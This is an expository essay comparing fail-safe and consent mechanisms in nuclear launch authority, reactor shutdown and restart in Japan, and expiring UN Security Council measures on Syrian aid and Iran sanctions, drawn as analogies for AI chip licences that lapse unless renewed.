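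A government can make retaliation harder to prevent by allowing any one of several people to order it. Suppose an attacker expects an 80 percent chance of silencing the president and a 50 percent chance of silencing each of seven commanders. If only the president can order retaliation, the attack has an 80 percent chance of preventing it. If any of the eight can, and the attacker's chances against each are independent, that falls to 0.8 × 0.5⁷, or about 0.6 percent. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, because one blow to the communications network could isolate several commanders together, but the improvement would still be large.

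The drawback is that eight people could start a war by mistake or on their own initiative. A rule that forces must not fire unless they receive an order protects best against that, but it also rewards an enemy for striking the leadership first. Governments that fear such a strike have therefore adopted other rules for what happens when no message comes, and these rules are quite different from one another.

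### Commanders who could act alone

Eisenhower and his successors authorised commanders in advance, including, by Blair's account, middle-ranking as well as senior generals and admirals. Kennedy's advisers thought the arrangement risked an unauthorised launch, but Kennedy left it in force.

The condition that the president be out of reach was easy to meet. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command as an analyst in those years, found that communications between Washington and the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii failed for part of every day. The admiral in Hawaii had also delegated his authority to subordinates, whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with him. An ordinary radio outage could therefore give nuclear authority to officers several levels below the president, though only in circumstances that the instructions covered, such as an attack.

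Until October 1968, a plan known as Furtherance provided for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack left the president dead or missing. Both countries would have been struck even if only one was responsible, and even if it had used only conventional weapons. President Johnson then approved a change that called for a limited response against the country that had attacked.

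The US government did not officially confirm advance delegation until 1998. Ellsberg found the secrecy odd, because delegation discourages a decapitating strike only if the enemy knows about it. Soviet planners may have guessed, but to the extent that they did not, the United States risked an unauthorised launch and gained little deterrence.

Blair added in a 2008 letter that the military, not the president, holds the codes that authenticate launch orders and unlock missiles, and has spread them among many commanders so that an attack on the highest headquarters cannot paralyse the force. The president's codes are neither necessary nor sufficient to enable a missile. Blair gave the same fear of such an attack as the reason SAC had bypassed its coded locks by setting them to eight zeroes. The Clinton administration reportedly withdrew much of the delegated authority around 1993 but left the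 codes with the commanders.

### A letter in a submarine's safe

Britain is small enough that a few warheads could destroy its government, and the submarines that carry its nuclear weapons might be out of contact when that happened. Each new prime minister therefore writes a *letter of last resort* by hand to the commander of each of the four missile submarines, and the letters are kept in safes on board. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that the British government no longer exists. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

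The choices are thought to include retaliating, holding fire, leaving the decision to the commander, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. A British crew needs no code from London to fire, so it could carry out any of these instructions by itself.

A British commander who hears nothing from London turns to a letter whose instructions only the prime minister knows. An enemy cannot tell whether the letter orders retaliation or restraint. A prime minister can therefore order restraint without weakening the deterrent, as long as the order stays secret.

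A submarine commander could mistake a communications failure for the destruction of the country. The commander is supposed to make a series of checks first, reportedly including whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. A submarine in hiding has time to make them properly. The same arrangement would be much riskier for a missile crew in a silo, who might have only minutes before enemy warheads arrived.

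### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also feared decapitation but would not delegate launch authority in advance, which Blair calls anathema in a political culture of centralised control. Instead they built Perimeter, a system of rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles below if the leadership and its communications were gone. The United States had rockets for the same purpose from 1963 until the early 1990s, but somebody had to decide to fire them.

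Accounts of Perimeter differ over whether a person must make the final decision to launch. In 1993 *The New York Times* described a largely automatic system. Military officials would switch it on in a crisis, and it would signal the rockets to launch if sensors then detected a nuclear attack on Moscow and the links to top commanders broke. According to David Hoffman, a journalist who published a book on the subject in 2009, a leader would switch the system on, alerting three duty officers in a deep bunker. If the leadership died in an attack, those officers would decide whether to launch the rockets.

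In both versions, somebody has to switch the system on first, and silence has no effect without signs of a nuclear attack. The versions differ on what happens after Moscow is destroyed. In the 1993 version, silence and explosions together trigger a launch. In Hoffman's, they give three officers the authority to enable a launch, and no rockets are launched unless the officers act.

Hoffman's account is probably nearer the truth. The War Zone notes that other reports of a "semi-automatic" system had begun to appear by the time his book was published, and concludes from more recent reporting that neither Russia nor the United States has a fully automatic one. But few details of Perimeter are public. Three officers trained to launch in these circumstances also might not be much of a safeguard.

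Perimeter may also have made a launch on a false warning less likely. Hoffman explained that a Soviet leader who did not know whether missiles were coming could switch on the system and leave the decision to others. Without that option, the leader might have felt compelled to fire on a doubtful warning, for fear of being killed before it could be confirmed. This benefit depends on the leader trusting the system and on its sensors not mistaking something else for an attack on Moscow.

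Two retired American officers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed in 2019 that the United States build an automatic system of its own. Other specialists quickly objected, and the United States has shown no sign of adopting the idea. China seems to have kept a loss of contact from triggering anything, at least on land. If communications fail, its central command can send teams to deliver launch orders in person. This is slow and works only if the weapons and some of the leadership survive. Teams would also struggle to reach a submarine at sea, and Fiona Cunningham, a scholar of Chinese nuclear strategy, does not rule out that China has given its submarine commanders launch authority in advance.

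## Nuclear reactors, automatic shutdown and consent to restart

A power reactor is more like an AI data centre than any weapon is. It runs day and night, its owner earns money only while it runs, and its customers depend on it but have no say in how it is managed. Yet somebody has to be able to stop it within seconds. The two are also similar in scale. Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan, a 1,315-megawatt reactor according to Nuclear News' *Japan's TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response* (2026), could power all the computing hardware in the largest data centre on Epoch AI's list.

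American reactors have shut down unexpectedly thousands of times, usually for days. In Japan, nearly all reactors shut down after 2011, and most have never restarted.

### Rods held up by electricity

Splitting atoms in a reactor release neutrons that split more atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them ends the reaction. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the rods above the fuel. If the current stops, the rods drop into the fuel within a few seconds. Engineers call this rapid shutdown a *trip* or *scram*.

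*Reactor Protection System* (2008), a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, explains that the system must fail to a safe condition when it loses power. It therefore acts by cutting current, so the reactor shuts down by default if the current is lost. The system draws on four separate power supplies.

In the design the manual describes, four sensor channels measure each important quantity, such as pressure or coolant flow. While a channel's reading is acceptable, a device keeps a set of relays (electrically operated switches) energised. When the reading reaches its limit, the relays lose power. If this happens in any two channels, circuit breakers open and the rods fall. Both channels must detect the same problem, so one low-pressure signal and one high-power signal together would not trip the reactor.

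The manual explains why there are four channels by starting with one and adding one at a time. A single channel might miss an emergency. If there are two and either can trip the reactor, a miss is much less likely, but a false alarm from either causes a needless shutdown. A 2-of-3 rule, which trips the reactor when at least two of three channels signal an emergency, tolerates one fault of either kind. To see the size of the effect, suppose each channel has a 1 percent chance of missing a real emergency and a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, and that faults are independent.

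| Channels needed for a trip | Chance of missing an emergency | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

The fourth channel is mainly for maintenance. To test a channel in a 2-of-3 system, technicians put it into its tripped state, so a false alarm from either of the other two stops the reactor. With four channels, they can take one out of service and still have a 2-of-3 system.

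Other reactors group their sensors differently. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a "one out of two taken twice" arrangement, with two sensors in each of two groups. A trip needs a signal from at least one sensor in each group. Two failed sensors in the same group can block a trip, whereas a 2-of-4 system is blocked only if three fail.

The percentages in the table are valid only if faults are independent, and real faults sometimes are not. In February 1983, sensors at Salem unit 1 in New Jersey signaled a trip, but both trip breakers stuck. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. In the manual's design, two separate mechanisms can open each breaker.

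Sensor voting is a good guide to handling faults and outages but a poor guide to handling disagreement, because it deals with instruments that may be broken, not with parties that may gain by withholding a signal.

The manual's overpower limit works like a renewable permission to increase power. When a reactor is running at 20 percent power, the limit is 30 percent. At 26 percent an alarm sounds, and the operator presses a set of buttons to raise the limit to 40 percent. The operator keeps raising the limit in steps until it reaches 106.5 percent. If the operator does nothing, the reactor can continue at its present level but will trip if its power rises much further. A chip licence could work in a similar way, so that without a new approval, existing computing work could continue but not expand.

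### The frequency of unplanned shutdowns

In 1980, American plants averaged 7.3 automatic scrams per 7,000 hours of operation (roughly a year), according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports more than 500 scrams in 1985 and about 50 in fiscal year 2007, when 104 reactors were operating.

The decline was uneven. *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*, also from the NRC, gives 0.64 automatic scrams per reactor in 1999, 0.75 in 2003 and 0.29 in 2008. In August 2003 a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Canada tripped nine American reactors on the same day.

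Annual scram totals have been fairly steady recently. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an industry website's tally of NRC reports, shows an average of 41 a year over the last five full years and 19 in 2026 up to 10 November. These figures include shutdowns that operators started by hand, which account for 315 of the 779 scrams since 2011.

The control rods fall in seconds, but NukeWorker finds that a reactor takes about 11 days on average to return to 95 percent power. At that rate, 41 scrams a year take up about 450 reactor-days, or 1.3 percent of the year for a fleet of about 94 reactors. The lost output is probably smaller, since a reactor produces some power as it recovers. Owners can tolerate a default to off when the losses are this small, but they needed decades of work to reduce them this far. PNNL credits better training and maintenance for much of the early improvement.

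### Heat after shutdown

A trip ends the chain reaction, but the radioactive material the reaction left in the fuel continues to give off heat. This *decay heat* is about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full heat output just after shutdown and about half a percent a day later. In a reactor the size of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, half a percent is still nearly 20 megawatts. If nothing carries the heat away, the fuel can melt.

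Most trips do not endanger the reactor's cooling. Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, counted 41 events that led to trips at American plants in 2022, though a single trip can appear in more than one category. Thirty-four were ordinary disturbances with no direct effect on the systems that remove decay heat. The other seven involved the loss of the water supply to the steam generators or reactor, or of the usual place to send the heat. A loss of outside power can be more serious. It can make a safe shutdown harder to reach and maintain, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024).

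On 11 March 2011 an earthquake triggered the automatic shutdown of the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's north-eastern coast, and the control rods went in as designed. The tsunami that followed flooded the backup power equipment, and without power the operators could not keep the fuel cool. All three reactors melted down, and about 160,000 people fled the area. Loss of power makes the rods drop in a pressurised-water reactor, but in almost any reactor it can also stop the pumps needed to cool the fuel after shutdown.

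An AI chip needs no cooling once it stops, so any danger in stopping it comes from interrupting the work it was doing for someone else.

### How Japan's reactors stopped

Before the accident, Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. The law required each one to stop for inspection about every 13 months. An inspection usually took a few months, and then the company restarted the reactor.

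Eleven reactors automatically shut down in the earthquake, including the three that later melted down. In May 2011 the prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked Chubu Electric Power to halt two reactors at Hamaoka, on a coast where seismologists expected a large earthquake, and to leave a third switched off. Kan had no legal power to order this, but the company complied.

Most of the others ran until their next inspection and then stayed off. Governors and mayors were unwilling to approve restarts so soon after the accident, and in July the government added a new condition, a "stress test" of how well each plant would withstand a disaster. When Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 stopped on 26 March 2012, Tomari 3, on the northern island of Hokkaido, became the country's only running reactor. Tomari 3 stopped on 5 May, less than fourteen months after the accident.

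Japan's nuclear plants shut down without a national order, on a timetable set mostly by the inspection rule. Its drafters had intended only a maintenance check, but the rule had become a renewable permission to operate for about 13 months. Once restarts were no longer routine, the whole fleet ran out of permission in little more than one inspection cycle. *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), says that all the plants "suspended operation for safety measures to be taken", which sounds like a single decision.

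A minister who ordered every reactor closed at once would have had to take responsibility for losing more than a quarter of the country's electricity, whereas under the inspection rule each governor only had to wait.

The first reactors to restart were Oi 3 and 4 in Fukui Prefecture, in July 2012. The Japan Times' *Debate growing over 'local' reactor consent* (2012) reported that support was growing in Fukui's host towns, while opposition was growing among leaders in neighbouring Shiga and Kyoto, and in Osaka. The Osaka region used much of the electricity from Fukui's plants, and its leaders dropped their opposition at the end of May, when the power company was warning of a summer shortage.

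Both reactors stopped for their next inspections in September 2013, and Japan again had none running until Sendai 1 started in August 2015. METI calls Sendai the first restart, presumably because it was the first under the safety rules Japan adopted after the accident.

### Legal permission and customary consent

Those rules came from the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent body that Japan set up in 2012. By law, a company needs its approval to restart a reactor. *Disagreeing with 'local agreement'* (Nakazawa and Tatsumi, 2021) explains that towns and prefectures have no comparable legal power over restarts. Their influence comes from custom and from the safety agreements they sign with power companies. Even so, METI calls local understanding "essential", and companies do not normally restart a reactor until the host town and prefecture agree.

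Because the arrangement rests on custom, people can dispute who counts as a holder. After the accident, the government extended the area that must prepare for a nuclear emergency from 10 to 30 kilometres around each plant, and many towns in the larger zone wanted a say. At the Genkai plant in the south-west, four of the eight mayors in the zone opposed a restart, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF). The company sought agreement only from the host town and Saga Prefecture, and Genkai restarted in 2018. If all eight mayors had been holders, any one of them could have prevented the restart.

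At Hamaoka, seven more municipalities asked to join the safety agreement. Nakazawa and Tatsumi thought that a restart would be almost impossible if it needed the consent of all seven. The company's 2016 agreement with these municipalities did not mention consent.

Nakazawa and Tatsumi also surveyed 2,052 residents of the surrounding prefecture in 2019. Most did not support the customary procedure, and many wanted a wider area to take part, including cities that use the electricity. Many also distrusted local governments and experts. Requiring more parties to consent would address the complaint about who takes part but make agreement harder to reach.

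Courts can halt running reactors and block idle ones from restarting. In March 2016 a court in Otsu, in Shiga prefecture, ordered a halt to two reactors at Takahama, in neighboring Fukui. One of them was running, and the company shut it down the next day. Shiga's residents could sue even though their government had no vote on Fukui's reactors. A higher court lifted the order a year later. In 2022 another court ruled against restarting the reactors at Tomari. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada attributes that ruling to weak disaster preparations and concern about a nearby seismic fault.

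| Body | Source of its power | Over an idle reactor | Over a running reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulation Authority | Law | Can refuse approval | Can order a halt |
| Host town and prefecture | Custom and safety agreements | Can usually keep it off | Can ask for a halt |
| Other nearby towns | Sometimes a right to consultation | Can object | Can object |
| Courts | Law | Can forbid a restart | Can order a halt |

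After the national halt, each body whose consent a company needed to restart a reactor held authority to enable. A governor could keep a reactor off by doing nothing, but had much less power over one that was already running. In 2016 Satoshi Mitazono, the newly elected governor of Kagoshima, asked Kyushu Electric to halt the Sendai reactors, and the company refused. A governor who had withheld consent a year earlier could probably have prevented the restart.

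Delay also hurts the holder politically, especially where jobs and local revenue depend on the plant. In 2022 the governor of Shimane accepted a restart as "inevitable at present". According to World Nuclear News' *First Japanese BWR cleared for restart*, the governor's reasons included the local effects of leaving the reactor off.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is the largest nuclear plant in the world, and its owner, TEPCO, also ran Fukushima Daiichi. The regulator approved units 6 and 7 in December 2017. It later banned TEPCO from operating the plant after finding flaws in its protection against terrorism, and lifted the ban in December 2023. TEPCO then still needed Niigata Prefecture's consent to restart.

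The governor, Hideyo Hanazumi, agreed in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Japan's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Gets Formal Restart Approval* (2025) reported that the prefectural assembly endorsed the decision a month later in a vote on the local budget. In return, Hanazumi accepted national pledges on safety and emergency response, according to the Associated Press' *Japan Gets Local Consent, Clearing Last Major Hurdle*.

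World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor* put TEPCO's extra earnings from running both units at about 100 billion yen ($633 million) a year. In October 2025 the company offered to put about the same amount into Niigata Prefecture. The prefecture was in a strong position to ask for money, but the offer does not prove that it was holding out for it, because many residents had serious doubts about safety and about TEPCO.

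Unit 6 restarted on 21 January 2026, after 13 years and 10 months offline. The restart was a day late because an alarm had failed during a control rod test. Jiji Press' *TEPCO to Start Commercial Operations of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Reactor* (2026) reported that TEPCO stopped the reactor again soon after the restart. Commercial operation began in April, about 50 days later than planned. The next regular inspection is due in April 2027.

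Unit 7 never had the regulator's permission and the governor's consent at the same time. TEPCO loaded its fuel in April 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The safety rules gave the company until October 2025 to build a backup facility for controlling the reactor after a terrorist attack, and the work was years behind. The regulator's rules would have allowed unit 7 to run for about eighteen months, but the governor did not agree until after the deadline had passed. Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reported that in November 2026 TEPCO put off the restart for more than another year because the facility was still behind schedule.

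Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that only 15 of Japan's 54 reactors had restarted by June 2026. Some owners had decided that the required safety work was not worth the money, and by March 2020 the country was decommissioning 24 reactors. A reactor with nowhere to put its used fuel would also eventually have to stop, even if everyone with authority over it wanted it to run. Yamaguchi reported that the used-fuel pools at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and two other plants will be full in five years.

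### The cost of a long halt

Japan replaced most of the lost electricity by burning imported gas, oil and coal. In 2011 it ran its first annual trade deficit since 1980. METI estimated the extra fuel cost at 3.6 trillion yen (about $36 billion) in the 2013 fiscal year. By then average household electricity prices were about a fifth higher than in 2010, and industrial prices more than a quarter higher. The halt, a weaker yen and high world fuel prices all contributed.

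In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi looked for an effect on deaths. Japan's regional power companies had relied on nuclear power to different degrees, so their prices rose by different amounts, in some places by as much as 38 percent. The economists estimated how much people cut their electricity use when prices rose, then tested whether cold weather became deadlier where electricity had become more expensive.

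The economists estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, mainly because people used less heating in very cold weather. Those cities held 28 percent of the population, so the national total would be about 4,500 if the effect was the same everywhere. For comparison, they cited 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projection of about 130 eventual deaths from radiation.

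Comparing regions is a sensible way to separate the effect of prices from national trends, but the government was also urging people to save electricity and set different targets for different regions. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka studied those campaigns in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023) and found additional deaths mainly on very hot days, when people used less air conditioning. They attributed most of the fall in electricity use to the campaigns and other influences besides price. This casts doubt on how many deaths Neidell and colleagues can attribute to higher bills, though both studies suggest that using less electricity in extreme weather caused deaths.

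Neidell and colleagues concluded that halting nuclear power had probably killed more people than the accident. This does not settle whether the halt was a mistake, because keeping the other reactors off could not undo the accident. The deaths from higher prices must be compared with any deaths the halt prevented by avoiding another accident. Nobody knows that number, and it may well be zero.

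## Security Council measures that lapse unless renewed

The UN Security Council sets expiry dates deliberately, and its members know they will have to vote again to renew a measure, whereas the Japanese inspection rule that gave governors their hold over idle reactors was not written with bargaining in mind. In 2014 the Council allowed UN agencies to take aid into Syria without the Syrian government's consent. It renewed that permission ten times, but failed to renew it in July 2023.

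The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and ten serve two-year terms. A resolution on anything but procedure needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member can therefore veto a resolution by voting against it, but not by abstaining. Any seven members (n − k + 1, where n = 15 and k = 9) can also block a resolution by declining to support it.

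### What one veto achieves

When the Security Council is deciding whether to begin something, a veto stops it from acting. In other cases, the effect of a veto depends on what happens if no resolution passes.

| Matter before the Council | If no resolution passes | Effect of one veto |
|---|---|---|
| New sanctions or a new mission | Nothing starts | Prevents the action |
| Lifting sanctions that have no end date | The sanctions continue | Keeps the sanctions in force |
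| Renewing a permission that has an end date | The permission ends | Ends the permission |

In 1993, the legal scholar David Caron used the term *reverse veto* for a permanent member's power to keep open-ended sanctions in force. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council imposed sanctions with no end date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which either the United States or Britain could block even if the other fourteen members supported it. The main trade sanctions lasted until 2003. Caron proposed that the original resolution include a time limit or an easier voting rule for ending the measure.

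The prospect of a reverse veto can also discourage a government from agreeing to a measure. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018) describes a model in which the legislator whose consent is needed to start a policy may not be the one whose consent is needed to repeal it. The first legislator is less willing to start the policy if they expect to lose influence later. An expiry date addresses that worry because a state that agrees today can vote again in a year, but it also lets each permanent member end the measure alone by vetoing its renewal.

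### The reversion point

The economists Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much the outcome of a failed vote can matter. They considered local referendums, such as those on American school budgets, in which an official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If voters reject it, the law sets spending at a fall-back level that the official does not control. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), they used the term *reversion point* for this fall-back, the outcome if the parties fail to agree.

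Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $100 a head and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If rejecting the budget means spending $80, this voter will accept anything up to $120. If it means spending $50, the limit is $150. If it means closing the schools, the voter will accept $200, twice the preferred amount. When the voter's ideal is m and the reversion point, the spending that follows a rejection, is a lower amount r, the official can get 2m − r. Each dollar taken off the reversion point therefore adds a dollar to the budget. If r is at or above m, the official can get nothing extra.

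Oregon later provided a test. Before 1987, many of its school districts had a reversion point at or near zero. For the next few years, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least its previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of a no vote.

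Romer and Rosenthal had already suggested that "sunset" laws, which make government programmes expire unless legislators renew them, might strengthen some agencies rather than cut waste as reformers hoped. If most legislators were unwilling to lose a programme, the agency running it could ask for more money, because the alternative would be no funding at all.

In their model, power belongs to whoever makes the only offer. No Security Council member has that monopoly, because any member can propose a draft. A permanent member can come close by vetoing every draft except the one it prefers, but it still needs eight other members to vote for that draft and no other permanent member to veto it.

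### Aid across the Syrian border

By 2014 Syria's civil war had left millions of people in areas the government did not control, and few other governments trusted it to distribute aid there fairly. Resolution 2165 let the UN send supplies directly into Syria through four border crossings, two from Turkey and one each from Iraq and Jordan. The UN had to notify the Syrian government but did not need its consent. Russia, Syria's ally, voted for the resolution.

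| Decision | Crossings | Length | Votes (for–against–abstaining) | Russia's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 4 | 180 days | 15–0–0 | In favour |
| December 2014, 2015 and 2016 | 4 | 12 months each | 15–0–0 each time | In favour |
| December 2017 | 4 | 12 months | 12–0–3 | Abstained |
| December 2018 | 4 | 12 months | 13–0–2 | Abstained |
| January 2020 | 2 | 6 months | 11–0–4 | Asked for two crossings and six months; got both |
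| July 2020 | 1 | 12 months | 12–0–3 | Asked at first for one crossing and six months; got the single crossing |
| July 2021 | 1 | 6 months, plus 6 more after a report | 15–0–0 | Asked for six months, with renewal tied to a report; got much of it |
| July 2022 | 1 | 6 months | 12–0–3 | Asked for six months; got it |
| January 2023 | 1 | 6 months | 15–0–0 | In favour |
| July 2023 | None | None | 13–1–1 | Asked for six months; vetoed nine |

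Russia and China argued from the start of the dispute that deliveries without the government's consent were a temporary exception. They wanted the UN to replace those deliveries with "cross-line" aid, which crosses the front line from government territory.

The July 2020 negotiations show how a deadline can lead both sides to change their offers. The permission was to expire on Friday 10 July. Belgium and Germany, which drafted the Council's texts on Syrian aid, proposed two crossings for twelve months, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. Russia proposed one crossing for six months and got four votes. Belgium and Germany then proposed keeping both crossings for six months. That draft won thirteen votes, but Russia and China also vetoed it. On Friday evening Russia offered one crossing for twelve months. Four members voted for it and seven against.

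The next day, after the permission had expired, the Council adopted a Belgian and German text allowing one crossing for twelve months. The evening before, it had rejected a Russian draft with the same number of crossings and the same duration. Security Council Report's *Six Days, Five Resolutions, One Border Crossing* (2020), by an independent group that follows the Council's work, notes that both Russian drafts had also asked for a report on how sanctions were affecting Syria. Russia failed to add a similar request to the final text, and its amendment on cross-line aid fell one vote short.

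In 2021 Council members argued mostly about how long the renewal should last. The United States and its allies wanted twelve months, and Russia wanted six. They settled on six months plus another six, "subject to the issuance of the Secretary General's substantive report" (UN Security Council, 2021). Western members said this meant twelve months, but Vasily Nebenzya, the Russian ambassador, said the second half depended on real progress on the ground. Deliveries continued into the second half without another vote, so the ambiguity did no harm.

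Russia vetoed a twelve-month renewal of the permission for cross-border aid to Syria on 8 July 2022, and the permission expired two days later. On 12 July the Council renewed it for six months and required a further resolution for any extension. France, Britain and the United States abstained. The United Nations (2022) noted that Council disagreement had not caused such uncertainty in recent memory. Human Rights Watch, quoted in Arab News' *UN Security Council passes 6-month extension of cross-border Syria aid*, accused Russia of "blackmailing Council members" and pointed out that the renewal would expire in the middle of winter.

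### Other reasons for the concessions

Russian threats do not account for every lost crossing. The crossing from Jordan had been out of use since 2018, when Syrian government forces retook the south, so the Council gave up little by dropping it in 2020. China shared Russia's views on Syrian sovereignty and cast two of the vetoes in July 2020. Among the elected members, South Africa and Viet Nam voted for both Russian drafts, apparently because they would accept any text that kept some aid moving. Because of the pandemic, the Council was voting in writing, normally over 24 hours, so it could not quickly try a new draft when one failed. It did cut the voting period to two hours for Russia's second draft.

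The 2021 agreement resulted in good part from diplomacy between Washington and Moscow. Presidents Biden and Putin met on 16 June, and their envoys discussed the outline of a deal on 2 July, according to Security Council Report's *Getting Across the Line on Syria's Cross-Border Mechanism* (2021). Russia gained firmer language on cross-line aid and on rebuilding services such as water and schools. The United States refused to discuss sanctions, and Russia conceded the point. The outcome looks more like an ordinary exchange than a surrender to a holdout.

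The renewals of July 2020 and July 2022 are better evidence of holdout power. Both times, members that had just rejected Russia's terms accepted most of them within days, and the obvious change in between was that the permission had expired.

### The renewal that failed

In July 2023 the two sides' final positions on the length of the renewal were only three months apart. Brazil and Switzerland, by then the drafters, had come down from twelve months to nine, while Russia stayed at six. The United Arab Emirates relayed a suggestion of six months plus three more if Syria agreed in writing, but the drafters left it out because they expected most members to reject it.

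On 11 July, thirteen members voted for a nine-month renewal, but Russia vetoed it. Russia's own draft then got two votes, from Russia and China. France, Britain and the United States voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained.

The programme ended over a difference of three months, even though the Council had unanimously accepted a six-month renewal in January. The difference mattered because six months from July would end in January, while nine would end in April. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations* reports the French representative saying that a six-month renewal would have left Syria facing uncertainty in winter. A lapse in January would hurt more people than one in April, so whoever chose the date also affected how strong Russia's threat would be at the next renewal.

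The effect of a lapse had also changed, because aid could now cross the border without the Council's authorisation. After an earthquake in February 2023, Syria itself opened two more crossings from Turkey for three months, and in May it extended them for another three. Two days after the veto, Syria gave the UN six months' permission to use Bab al-Hawa, the last crossing the Council had authorised.

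Syria attached conditions that barred the UN from communicating with groups Syria called terrorist and required that the Red Cross and Syrian Red Crescent supervise distribution. UN officials objected that neither organisation was present in the area. The UN and Syria did not reach an understanding until August, and convoys returned to Bab al-Hawa in September.

This fall-back was probably better for Russia than any resolution, since aid would continue and its ally would control the permission. It was worse for Western governments than a Council mandate, but better than no aid. Russia therefore had less to lose by letting the mandate lapse, and Western governments had less reason to make concessions to renew it.

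Here too there were other causes. Relations had deteriorated since Russia invaded Ukraine, and The New Arab's *The evolving political dynamics of Syria's cross-border aid* (2023) argued that Arab governments had given Syria more leverage by restoring ties with Damascus. Russia might have been less willing to compromise in 2023 even without the new crossings.

The outcome still surprised many people, because Russia had vetoed four earlier drafts on cross-border aid since 2019 and the Council had gone on to agree each time. Security Council Report's *The Demise of the Syria Cross-border Aid Mechanism* (2023) observes that a Russian veto had come to seem part of the negotiations. But Nebenzya was serious this time when he said, before the vote on Russia's draft, that if it failed, the mechanism "can as well shut down".

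### The snapback clause on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and six powers (the five permanent members and Germany) agreed to lift sanctions in return. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which ended six earlier resolutions against Iran. The United States and its European allies wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal. That would ordinarily take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

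The drafters got round the veto by changing what would happen if the Council adopted nothing. The procedure, known as *snapback*, had four steps:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. Council members have ten days to put forward a resolution that would *continue* the sanctions relief. If none does, the Council's president must.
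3. The Council votes within thirty days of the complaint.
4. If it has not adopted the resolution by then, the old sanctions apply again.

Under the clause, the sanctions relief continued indefinitely until someone complained. It then lapsed after thirty days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to continue it. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, but none could use a veto to save the relief, because the sanctions returned without a resolution. France or Britain could therefore be practically certain of ending the relief by complaining and then vetoing the resolution to continue it.

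The United States was the first to invoke the snapback clause, in August 2020, although it had left the Iran nuclear deal two years earlier. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members denied that it still had the right to do so. The Council's president took no action, and most governments did not treat the UN sanctions as restored. The Biden administration withdrew the American claim in 2021.

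France, Germany and Britain made their own complaint on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits, and had restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. The three governments offered to support a delay of up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but the three governments did not think that was enough.

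South Korea, which held the presidency in September, put the required resolution to a vote on the 19th. Four members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted to continue the relief, nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the whole arrangement by six months failed by the same 4–9–2 vote. Because each draft got only four of the nine votes it needed, the vetoes of France, Britain and the United States made no difference. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

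Iran, Russia and China argued that the complaint was invalid because the Europeans had not completed the dispute procedure in the 2015 deal, and because states that had failed to meet their own commitments under the deal could not invoke its penalties. The United States had left the deal in 2018, and in 2023 the Europeans had kept some sanctions they were due to lift. Iran described its own breaches as a lawful response. The Europeans replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that years of talks had followed.

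The Europeans had the better case about Iran's conduct, because Resolution 2231 required the complaining state only to *believe* that there was significant non-performance. The procedural objection was more serious. Under the 2015 deal, the complaining state was expected to describe good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute process, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether a process begun five years earlier was enough.

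No court settled whether the sanctions had returned. The United States and the European Union treated them as restored, while Iran, Russia and China told the UN in October that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the sanctions had not returned. UN sanctions depend on governments to enforce them, so this lapse took effect in some countries and not in others, whereas a chip whose licence expires stops working regardless of its owner's view of the law.

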